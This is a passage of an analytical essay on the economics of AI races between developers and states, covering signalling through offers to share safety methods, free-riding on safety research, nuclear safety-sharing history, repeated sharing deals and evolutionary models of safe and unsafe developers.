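The recipient learns almost nothing from an offer that nearly every helper would have made. If the two types of helper make offers 80% and 75% of the time, an offer raises the belief in the example from 50% to 52%, and silence lowers it to 44%. A law requiring every developer to share its safety methods would remove the signal entirely if everyone obeyed. The recipient also learns little from an offer of an old or generic method, because any helper could make it without losing anything.

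Requiring disclosure can have other drawbacks, though. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project, each with its own evidence about whether the project is worthwhile. In the model, policies promoting disclosure by every firm may backfire, especially when competition is severe. Those firms disclose evidence about the project, so the result is only a loose guide to sharing safety methods.

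A third party can also weaken the signal. If an independent institute collects methods from several developers and passes them on without naming the source, the recipient cannot tell which developer had them. Something similar exists for nuclear security. NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation, reports that competition between the United States and China has derailed official engagement in this area. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a meeting for experts from both countries. Advice given at such a meeting presumably reveals less about either government's position than an official offer would.

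Silence is ambiguous when the recipient doesn't know whether the helper was free to share. Angenendt and Ganglmair cite a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure is costly, so an outsider cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or has good news that is too costly to reveal. If secrecy laws prevent half of all helpers from sharing, whatever their position, the rates in the example halve to 40% and 10%. An offer still raises the belief to 80%, but silence lowers it only to 40%.

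### When an offer looks like worry

The recipient might instead conclude that the helper fears the recipient's accidents. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, said of the locks that prevent unauthorised launches: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." A helper with that view would make the offer whether or not it was far ahead. But an offer from a helper that worried only about rivals nearly ready to deploy would suggest that the race was close.

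The helper may instead be struggling with its own safety work. It might share a half-finished method hoping the recipient will improve it, or because it would like both sides to slow down. If such helpers are mostly in close races, the rates in the example could reverse, to 20% for helpers that are far ahead and 80% for the rest. An offer would then lower the recipient's belief that the helper is far ahead to 20%. A recipient that thought the two explanations equally likely would learn nothing about the gap from the offer.

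The content of an offer may help the recipient judge whether the helper has solved the safety problem. A finished method, with a record of the faults it has found, suggests that the helper has, while a proposal to work on the problem together suggests that it hasn't. The content may also reveal a danger in the recipient's own systems that the recipient didn't know about, which could make it more careful whatever it believes about the gap between the two sides.

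### What the United States shared and refused to share

The history of nuclear weapons offers a check on these ideas. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) uses interviews and archives to study four cases in which the United States could have given another country methods for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions.

| Country | Period | Kind of technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
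| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | basic | shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | complex | withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | complex | withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | complex | shared |

Ding argues that the technology affects whether a country can help. A donor can explain the basic idea of an electronic lock fairly easily. More complex methods depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that specialists find hard to write down. Scientists on both sides need trust to pass it on without giving away sensitive information, and they build that trust through close technical cooperation.

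Fear of revealing sensitive information therefore played a part, according to Ding, but it doesn't seem to have been fear of revealing who was ahead. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began to cooperate, the United States was pre-eminent in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and China was a latecomer eager to learn. China would have learned little about the gap from an American offer.

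The United States was also the more experienced side in all four cases but shared in only two, so being ahead was not enough to produce an offer. This is a reason to doubt rates as far apart as 80% and 20%.

Earlier studies that Ding discusses give other reasons for refusing. Some officials may fear that helping a country secure its nuclear weapons would look like approval of them, and so encourage other countries to build their own. In that case, the helper is worried about the signal it sends to countries outside the race. Another concern is risk compensation, in which a country with better protection against accidents might adopt a riskier nuclear posture.

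Four cases with one donor cannot settle which of these reasons mattered most. The only complex technology the United States shared went to Russia after the Cold War, when the two countries were less hostile, so it is hard to separate the effect of trust between scientists from that of reduced hostility between governments. A refusal to share a basic technology would have tested Ding's explanation more severely, but none of the four cases is one.

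If Ding is right, how a developer shares an AI safety method with a rival matters, as well as the decision to offer it. The developer can send a set of test questions as a file, but sharing a method for finding hidden faults inside a model might require engineers from both companies to work together on a real system. The rival's engineers could learn far more about the developer's capabilities from that work than from the offer.

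## Free-riding when safety research spills over

A rival that accepts a safety method may respond by doing less safety research of its own. The method takes it part of the way to the level of safety it wanted, so it can stop work sooner. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's work while cutting back on one's own.

Safety research is prone to free-riding because one side's research can benefit the other side without payment. The spillover is the share of the research that does so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI developers, reports that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds. AI safety research produces mostly intangible assets, and much of its cost comes up front. The paper therefore suggests that developers probably do too little exploratory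 safety research.

### A model of spillovers

A small model, invented for this purpose and unpublished, shows how free-riding works. Two sides each choose an amount of safety research, z. A side's safety knowledge, S, is its own research plus a share β of its rival's, where β is the spillover:

S = z + β × (rival's z).

This knowledge is worth bS − S²/2 to the side that has it, and each unit of research costs that side c. One more unit of knowledge is therefore worth b − S, which falls as S grows. A side continues its research until the next unit is worth no more than c, which happens at S = b − c regardless of the spillover.

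In the table, b is 10 and both sides have the same costs.

| Spillover, β | Cost of research, c | Research per side | Safety knowledge per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.3 | 8 |

If half of each side's research reached the other and both kept doing 6 units, each would have 9 units of knowledge. But neither side finds more than 6 units of knowledge worth the extra research, so both cut back to 4 units of research, which still gives each of them 6 units of knowledge. The spillover saves each side 2 units of research but makes nobody safer. Both sides still benefit, because each one's payoff rises from 18 to 26. People outside the race, who would also suffer in a disaster, gain nothing, and they lose if the two sides use the saved effort to go faster.

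A lower price for research works differently because it changes how much knowledge each side wants. When the price, c, falls from 4 to 2 for both sides, each wants 8 units, and the spillover doesn't stop them from reaching that amount.

The same difference appears when only one side gets help. Suppose the spillover is 0.5 and the helper gives the recipient finished results worth 2 units of knowledge. The recipient cuts its own research from 4 units to 1.3 and stays at 6 units of knowledge. The helper now learns less from the recipient's research, so it raises its own from 4 units to 5.3.

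If the helper instead lowers the recipient's cost of research from 4 to 2, the recipient raises its research from 4 units to 6.7 and its knowledge from 6 to 8. This time the helper free-rides by cutting its own research to 2.7 units, and its knowledge stays at 6. Total research still rises, from 8 units to 9.3.

A rival that reads a list of the targeting faults engineers have found in a drone swarm can cancel the trials that would have produced it. A simulator that tests any new swarm for such faults makes further research cheaper, but the rival benefits only by running more tests. Many real methods both supply finished results and make further research cheaper. The model also leaves out the race, so it can't show whether a side with cheaper safety research would deploy a more dangerous system.

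### Gifts too large to crowd out

A gift does raise safety if it is larger than the recipient's own target. With no other spillover and a target of 6, a gift of 2 units reduces the recipient's own research to 4, and a gift of 6 reduces it to zero. Beyond that, the recipient has no research left to cut, so a gift of 8 raises its knowledge from 6 units to 8.

A helper with the same target would never have that much to give. But suppose research costs the helper only 1 per unit, so its target is 9, while the recipient's cost is still 4. If half of each side's research reaches the other, the recipient does 2 units of its own and ends up with 6. If two thirds does, the recipient does none and still ends up with 6. If the helper shares everything, the recipient has 9. Sharing a little is therefore the least useful policy for a careful helper with a careless rival. Stafford and colleagues also warn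 against small improvements, but because in their model these can lead a state to deploy, while here they lead a side to stop testing.

Complete crowding out depends on each unit of research costing the same as the last. Suppose instead that the next unit costs two thirds of the number of units already done, so it still costs 4 when a side has done 6. A spillover of 0.5 then raises each side's knowledge from 6 to 6.9. If neither side cut its research, knowledge would rise to 9, so crowding out cancels about 70% of the gain.

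The model also treats the two sides' research as interchangeable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the European Union's view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. If one company knows how to find hidden faults and another knows how to repair them, a result from the first makes the second's next experiment more useful, which tends to encourage the second to do more research rather than less.

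### Research spillovers between competing firms

A standard economic model of research spillovers between rivals comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In the model, two firms may cooperate on research while still competing for customers. Each firm's research lowers its own production cost and, through the spillover, its rival's.

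The table compares firms that choose their research separately with firms that choose it together to maximise their combined profit. In both cases they compete afterwards. The price is 100 minus total output, each unit initially costs 40 to make, and x units of research cost 2x². (The numbers are invented, and the results follow from the model's equations.)

| Spillover | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen together |
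|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

Firms that choose how much research to do separately do less as the spillover grows, because more of their research helps a competitor undercut them. If they choose together, they consider the effect on both firms. They agree to do less research than they would separately when there is no spillover, since one firm's research then only takes business from the other. A large spillover leads them to agree to do more, because each firm's research lowers both firms' costs. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin later corrected an inverted inequality in their original article that had obscured this result.

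Joint research could therefore be a remedy when safety knowledge spreads easily between firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes organising it through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the law required AI firms to insure themselves through a mutual, they would in effect be buying into a joint venture for safety research, and no firm could refuse to pay and wait for the results.

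### What a shared disaster changes

Unlike a manufacturer, an AI developer that improves its rival's safety methods also protects itself, because a disaster would hit both. Safety is therefore a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines as something that is available to everyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others.

The spillover model can include this if each side values its rival's safety knowledge as much as its own. With b at 10, c at 4 and no spillover, each side still stops at 6 units of knowledge because its research doesn't reach its rival. Both would be better off at 8. With a spillover of 0.5, each side stops at 7.3, and both would be better off at 8.7. The spillover now makes everyone safer, because each unit of research adds one unit of knowledge to a side's own systems and half a unit to its rival's, and both additions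 protect the side that did the research.

Choosing research together therefore raises safety at any level of spillover. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint choice reduces research when spillovers are small, because the firms no longer do research to take business from each other. Safety research doesn't take business from anyone unless the recipient uses it to win the race. If the recipient does, as in the decisive races described earlier, some of the manufacturer's reluctance to share comes back.

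Even when a disaster would harm both sides, a small gift of safety research doesn't help. The shared risk gives the helper a stronger reason to give, but it doesn't make the recipient any less inclined to cut its own research. As long as the recipient is still doing some research of its own, it cuts that research until both sides are back where they started.

*Safety and performance with competing managers*, a blog post about a related race model, describes the same free-riding problem in a setting where no knowledge spills over. Any manager can cause a bad outcome for all of them. Each would rather rely on the others' safety efforts, so they all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together.

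Losses to outsiders widen the gap between how much developers invest in safety and how much would be best for society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many possible harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) adds that the burden of robust precautions falls on whoever slows down, narrows a deployment or pays for standby capacity, while the benefits are spread widely. Even two developers that coordinated perfectly with each other would not take outsiders' losses into account.

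### The sum, the weakest effort or the best one

How much free-riding to expect also depends on how the two sides' efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the supply may instead equal the smallest contribution, as with a dyke that floods at its lowest section, or the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) applies the same three cases to systems whose reliability depends on many people's work.

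The spillover model can be adapted to all three by giving both sides one common level of safety. In the table, b is still 10 and research costs the helper 4 per unit. The recipient starts out as the less careful side, with a cost of 6. (This is again an illustration, not a published result.)

| Common safety depends on | Before help | Recipient's cost falls to 4 | Recipient's cost falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
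| The sum of efforts | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| The weakest effort | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| The best effort | 4 or 6 | 6 | 6 or 8 |

When the two sides' research efforts are added together, the helper does all 6 units of research before it gives any help. Lowering the recipient's cost to 4 lets the two share the work, but the total stays at 6. The total rises only when research becomes cheaper for the recipient than for the helper, and then the recipient does all of it.

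When the weakest effort decides, the helper does only 4 units before the help, since anything beyond the recipient's 4 would be wasted. Making research cheaper for the recipient raises both sides' research to 6. Here help for the careless side makes the helper work harder too. Lowering the recipient's cost further achieves nothing, because the helper has become the limit. (Several equilibria exist under this rule, since neither side gains by doing more than the other. The table gives the safest.)

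When only the greater of the two efforts counts, one side does all the research and the other does none. The table gives two figures, depending on which side does the research. The recipient may prefer to leave the work to the helper even after its own cost falls to 2.

Theory implies that people free-ride least when the smallest contribution determines the level of a public good, and most when the largest one does. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this in experiments where people contributed in turn. Real cases can also fall between these two extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) studies "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which the smallest or largest contribution, respectively, matters most but the others also count.

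### Which rule fits accidents with military AI

One good method for testing drone swarms can serve every navy that has it, so discovering safety methods depends largely on the best single effort. Applying them depends on each navy's own effort, because one navy's tests don't repair another's drones.

If either side's system can start a disaster on its own, total risk is close to the sum of the two risks. Suppose one side's swarm has a 10% chance of starting an accidental war and the other's has a 2% chance. Total risk is then 11.8%. Halving the larger risk lowers the total to 6.9%, while halving the smaller one lowers it only to 10.9%. When the sides differ this much, the result is nearly the same as if the weaker safety effort alone determined the risk.

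There is less ordinary free-riding here than in the spillover model. If a government's rival has tested its drones properly, the government has slightly more reason to test its own. The rival's tests don't protect anyone from the government's drones, but they make the rival less likely to cause a disaster that the government's own tests couldn't prevent.

Other accidents happen only if both sides fail. A drone that fires by mistake might start a war only if the other side's systems automatically fire back. If the first failure has a 10% chance and the second a 2% chance, both happen only 0.2% of the time, and either side can prevent the war by itself. This resembles the best-effort rule, so each government may be tempted to leave the safeguards to the other.

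For most accidents with military AI, it seems best to start by adding the two sides' risks, with extra weight on the more dangerous side. These are the cases where a helper gains most from lowering a careless rival's cost of testing.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues build this idea into their race model. They observe that real races proceed in steps, and that each step may carry risk, so a state can cause a disaster without winning. They let the winner's safety count for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest:

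overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

At γ = 1 risk depends only on the winner, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and at γ = 0.5 it depends equally on both states. Risk rises as more of it depends on the loser, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. Because the same formula applies to both states, this result concerns a change in the technology rather than help to one side.

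One of the two forces behind the increase is selection. Losers tend to be less capable, and less capable states tend to take less care, so giving their safety more weight makes the race more dangerous even if nobody changes behaviour. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.1. With these choices, total risk is 50% if only the winner's safety counts, 60% if the loser's counts for a quarter, and 70% if the two count equally.

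The other force is moral hazard, or taking less care because someone else bears part of the consequences. Emery and colleagues use this term in their 2022 draft and call it a public-good effect in the later version. In the winner-only model, a state that wins gets the full benefit of its own precautions. When the loser's precautions also count, a state gets only part of that benefit if it wins. It gets the rest if it loses, when it cares less about the outcome.

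The effect is easiest to see when neither state knows any capabilities and there is no luck. Each state then chooses a safety level of

µ × [γ + (1 − γ) × (1 − e)] / (2e),

up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the highest possible capability and e is enmity. The terms in square brackets are what a small increase in safety is worth to the state, counting both the races it wins and those it loses. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.8, the safety level is 0.625 if only the winner counts, 0.5 if the loser counts for a quarter and 0.375 if they count equally. Total risk rises from 37.5% to 50% and then 62.5%. Both states always choose the same safety level here, so selection plays no part and the whole increase is moral hazard.

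When states know each other's capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on numerical simulations. At an enmity of 0.9 and with moderate or high decisiveness, risk falls steadily as the winner's share of overall safety rises from half to all. When each state knows only its own capability, there is also a subtler selection effect. If losers' safety also counts, weak states become more careful, while moderately strong states become the most dangerous and win more often. The private-information analysis builds on the published formula, so the doubts about that formula apply to it too.

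Emery-Xu and colleagues compare γ to the share of the benefit that a country keeps when it cuts its own pollution. According to research they cite, governments have reduced sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because a country keeps more of the benefit of cutting sulphur.

Reducing the score lost to safety still lowers total risk in this version. In an extension of the published formula, total risk falls from 62.5% to 53.1% if both states lose 0.8 units of score per unit of safety instead of 1, and the two states count equally. Moral hazard therefore shrinks the benefit from almost 16 percentage points, in the winner-only race described earlier, to about 9.

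When both sides' safety counts, one-sided help also reduces risk directly, which it doesn't do in a winner-only race. In the example with the careless laggard, if both sides count equally and a safety method raises the laggard's safety from 0.1 to 0.5, total risk falls from 70% to 50%, provided the leader's safety stays the same.

### Recent models of AI developers

Free-riding on safety research can't occur in several recent models of AI races. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances without either firm paying for it. Tan sketches a version in which states choose how much to invest in safety research, but one state's learning doesn't help the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* fixes every lab's safety effort, so its estimate that faster racing cancels 26–34% of a safety improvement includes no crowding out of safety research. It notes that labs free to choose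 their safety effort would move computing from serving customers into safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) lets several companies invest in the safety of the same system, but these are a model's provider and the firms that build products on it, not rivals. The paper assumes that the provider bears no liability for accidents. The provider's investment affects its income through the access fees it later negotiates with those firms.

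The closest match is *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), where the spillover is information about whether a system is safe. Two firms each decide whether to deploy now or to run limited trials and decide later. Deployment reveals whether a firm's technology is dangerous, and because AI companies build on similar foundations, the other firm also learns something about its own technology.

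An invented example shows why a firm might free-ride. Suppose two firms use the same technology, which has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns its owner 10 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs its owner 50 before the owner withdraws it. A firm that deploys first expects to lose 2 in the first period and earn 8 in the second, for a total of 6. A firm that waits and copies only a success expects 8, so each firm would prefer that the other deploy first. If neither does and trials reveal nothing about safety, both earn nothing.

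Choi and colleagues find that this can leave fewer firms deploying early than would maximize the firms' combined profit. A first-mover advantage has the opposite effect and can make both firms deploy too soon. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome shifts from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting. If the danger is high enough, neither firm would deploy early even if they coordinated.

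Free-riding may protect the public in this model because it makes firms wait. When a catastrophe would do great harm to society and later payoffs don't count for too much, the best outcome is for neither firm to deploy early. Better trials, which in the model improve for both firms, don't always make a race to the bottom less likely. If trials reveal more than a rival's deployment would, a firm has more reason to deploy early when its rival does, and each may rush because it expects the other to.

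Spillovers of capability research can also reduce risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research makes the frontier they all share more dangerous. In the baseline case, the labs slow to the same pace as under the best common speed rule, and risk falls by the same large amount.

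This result requires every lab to publish everything immediately, so it is little reassurance to a single helper whose safety method also reveals how its systems work. The paper also lists three ways real publication falls short. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

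## Reciprocal and conditional sharing in repeated races

A side that takes a rival's safety method and gives nothing back does well in a single exchange, but if the two expect to keep dealing with each other, it risks losing every method the rival would have shared later. That risk can sustain sharing between rivals who would otherwise free-ride.

### A repeated game of sharing

In an invented example, two labs each finish one new safety method per round and decide simultaneously whether to share it. Each lab starts the round with a payoff of 1. Sharing a method lowers a lab's payoff by 1, because it loses some of its lead, and receiving one raises its payoff by 3. Each lab therefore gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. A shared method lowers the cost of safety only for the lab that receives it, so the cost falls for both labs only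 if both share.

In a single round, each lab gains 1 by withholding, whatever the other does. In repeated rounds, suppose both labs follow a grim trigger, which means that each shares until the other withholds and then never shares again. Let w be the present value to a lab of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Sharing in every round is worth 3/(1 − w), and withholding now is worth 4 + w/(1 − w), so sharing lasts if w is at least 1/3.

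The weight, w, depends on a lab's patience and on the chance of a next round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 20% chance per round that the race ends, w is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and sharing holds. Sharing fails once the chance of ending rises above about 65%. At 70%, for example, w is 0.285. Stafford and colleagues' bitter race has only a 2.5% chance of lasting beyond the first period, so later rounds carry almost no weight.

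A high enough weight makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each lab expects the other to withhold, both withhold at any weight. Sharing also breaks down if both know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to share in that round, so neither can threaten to stop sharing in it. That removes the reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Sharing is easier to sustain when a disaster would harm both labs, because a lab that makes its rival safer also protects itself. If this protection is worth 0.5 to the giver in each round it shares, the required weight falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and sharing can be sustained even with the 70% chance of ending. If the protection is worth more than 1, each lab prefers to share whatever the other does. That is good for safety, but a lab can then no longer bargain by threatening to stop sharing, because its rival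 wouldn't believe the threat.

Safety methods also differ from most goods that countries trade, because knowledge once shared cannot be taken back. A lab that breaks the arrangement after ten rounds keeps all ten methods, so the other lab can only withhold future ones. If research stops producing new methods, this affects sharing in the same way as the end of the race. Suppose that, in addition to the 20% chance that the race ends, there is a 60% chance per round that research permanently stops producing new methods. The weight then falls from 0.76 to about 0.30, and sharing fails.

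Slow detection also weakens the threat. A lab that can withhold for L rounds before the other responds will share only if w^L is at least 1/3. With w = 0.76, this condition is barely met for a delay of four rounds and fails for five.

### The leader shares and the laggard stays out

A laggard with no safety methods worth trading can still offer restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary July 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, models this kind of deal. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

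Two states research AI. In each period, a state that does research pays a cost of 1 and has a fixed chance of making a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery proves decisive and is called transformative AI. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and its rival loses. The states split the benefit of an ordinary discovery if both have it, but a state keeps the whole benefit if only it has the discovery.

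Under the deal, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, both play the non-cooperative equilibrium from then on, which usually means racing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one state does research and it has already tested whatever it shares.

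Stafford and Trager model the sharing of technology in general, not safety methods. The shared knowledge may include ways to operate a technology safely, but they do not model investment in safety, so their model does not show what happens when one side's cost of safety falls. They note only that a laggard that stays out of the race would put less pressure on the leader to cut corners.

A state that agreed not to build autonomous weapons in exchange for safety methods would have little use for a method of testing those weapons. If the method made the weapons safer, it would also make breaking the deal more attractive. The leader might do better to offer tests for systems the laggard is allowed to build, such as software for logistics or medicine.

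### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. One large payment doesn't work without a court to enforce the deal, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can fail too, because the leader moves ahead while the laggard stands still. The laggard becomes less of a threat over time, and the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing before the payments stop, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so they may never make the deal.

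Sharing avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to the leader that it can always go back to racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. In other cases, only payments work.

### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

In the model, a dangerous race is easier to prevent when one side is far ahead if ordinary discoveries are not very valuable. A laggard that is far enough behind then drops out or accepts a deal, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable, the laggard would do research however far behind it was, and a deal may be possible only when the gap is moderate, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

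In the example of the Goldilocks effect, each state that does research has a 40% chance per period of making a discovery. Each discovery that advances the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total, and accidents from the laggard's research reduce each state's expected payoff by 0.25 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

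| Laggard's distance behind | Laggard's chance of winning an all-out race | Is a sharing deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | No, the laggard prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | No, the leader stops sharing |

The last column comes from the paper, and the chances of winning are calculated from its rules. When the laggard is one discovery behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. When it is three or more behind, the leader is no longer worried enough to share, because sharing cuts the leader's benefit from each shared discovery from 0.9 to 0.45 per period. The same numbers show how quickly regular payments would weaken a laggard that starts two discoveries behind. After standing still for ten periods, it would be about six behind, with roughly a 6% chance of winning.

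Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because a leader shares only when it has enough to lose. If the loser of the race loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard is willing to stay out whatever the gap between them, but the leader is never willing to share. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable compared with the losses from accidents, no gap allows a deal.

The historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and several could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty of 1968 therefore also promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to Stafford and Trager, the nuclear powers made this concession because some non-nuclear countries were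 close behind them, and most non-nuclear countries accepted it because they were not too close.

The treaty is encouraging but ambiguous evidence. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about forty could build them. Yet some studies that Stafford and Trager cite suggest that help with civilian nuclear technology made recipients more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies finds that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which made the help conditional, as it is in the model.

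### When one side cannot check on the other

Stafford and Trager extend the model to two kinds of cheating. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while it still receives the leader's discoveries. Using its secret discoveries openly would expose this research, and so would an accident. In some cases the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal. But if transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or very harmful, the laggard may do better to keep its promise even though nobody can check whether it does.

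In the second, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it can't insist on one transfer per discovery. Instead, the states agree on one transfer every K periods. If the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods, a transfer every two periods slowly closes the gap, and one every three periods slowly widens it. The gap also changes by luck. If it closes completely, the leader has nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest, so the deal collapses. A deal can still work if ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and each is unlikely to be transformative AI.

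In each extension, only one side can hide something, so neither covers the case where both can cheat at once. The results are more encouraging than those of Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint in research speed harder to sustain. Still, both models allow some restraint without perfect monitoring.

A threat to retaliate also works only if a country can carry it out in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in AI development that two countries can break in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats could advance and the less time its rival would have to respond. Better monitoring can make up for this, but only until it costs more than a country gains from the pause.

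In Gan's example, the pause can last until month 18.9, or until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to matched safety research and can verify it. The research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause further, to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. These dates are illustrative because they rest on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that a shared safety test could make an agreement last longer if it also helps inspectors check for secret development than if it only makes systems safer.

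### Safe and unsafe developers in an evolving population

The models so far assume that each side plans ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. Developers race in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer bears a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a faster speed s. Each round yields a small benefit b, which the two split according to speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize.

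A developer that always acts unsafely loses everything with probability p, and one that acts unsafely half the time loses everything with probability p/2. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe. Conditionally safe developers play tit-for-tat, acting safely in the first round and then copying the other developer's last move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two developers split the prize if both play safe or both play unsafe, but unsafe developers finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Safe play is therefore better for developers as a group if p > 1 − 1/s.

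But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. A developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often earns an average of a quarter of the prize by playing safe, and three quarters of the prize multiplied by s(1 − p) by playing unsafe. Safe play therefore tends to spread only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). Between the two thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though developers as a group would do better if everyone were safe. At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

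Making safety cheaper can mean lowering c or lowering s, and either change applies to every developer. The table compares the two using the published formulas, with b set to 4 and no chance that anyone detects unsafe play during the race. The changes to c and s are illustrative.

| Race | Safe play is better for the group above | Safe play tends to spread above |
|---|---|---|
| Short, unsafe speed 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
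| Short, unsafe speed 1.2 | 17% | 72% |
| Long, safety cost 1 | 50% | 25%, if conditional |
| Long, safety cost 0.5 | 25% | 12.5%, if conditional |

In a short race, lowering the cost of safety, c, has no effect because the prize is so much larger. Reducing the speed lost to safety helps a little. At a risk of 75%, for example, safe play now spreads where unsafe play did before. The range of risks in which unsafe play spreads against the common interest moves down and widens from 44 to 56 percentage points. It widens because it now includes risks such as 25%, at which developers are no less safe than before but would now gain by all being safe.

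Even when the speed advantage is tiny, the upper threshold is still about 67%, because the faster developer takes the whole prize. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, this result comes from leaving out luck. The range widens further with more than two developers, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

In long races, developers earn most of their income along the way, so the cost of safety matters and speed matters less. According to the formulas in *To regulate or not*, conditionally safe play tends to spread when the risk p is greater than c/b, which is 25% in the example. Unconditionally safe play needs a risk of about 64% to spread. Conditional developers do better because an unsafe rival can exploit them only once. This doesn't help in a short race, because a conditional developer that loses ground in the first round never catches up and loses the prize.

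Between 25% and 50%, conditionally safe play spreads in the long race even though developers would earn more if everyone were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. That conclusion is based only on the developers' own payoffs, so it offers little guidance on a disaster that would harm millions of other people.

The basic model also assumes that a setback affects only the unsafe developer. When Han and colleagues let the setback affect both developers, the results for short races stay the same. In long races, developers become more willing to take risks, since part of the damage falls on someone else.

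Stafford and Trager object that this approach leaves out strategic choice and assumes that a kind of natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. The objection is strongest for a race between two states, which have few others to copy and may not survive their first serious mistake. The model seems to fit the market for ordinary AI products better, since many companies compete there and can learn from each other's failures.

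### Pledges that bind only if both sides make them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the short race. Before racing, two developers may each pledge to act safely, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. A developer that breaks its pledge loses speed as a punishment. One that openly refuses to pledge can act unsafely without punishment, but developers willing to pledge will then act unsafely against it too.

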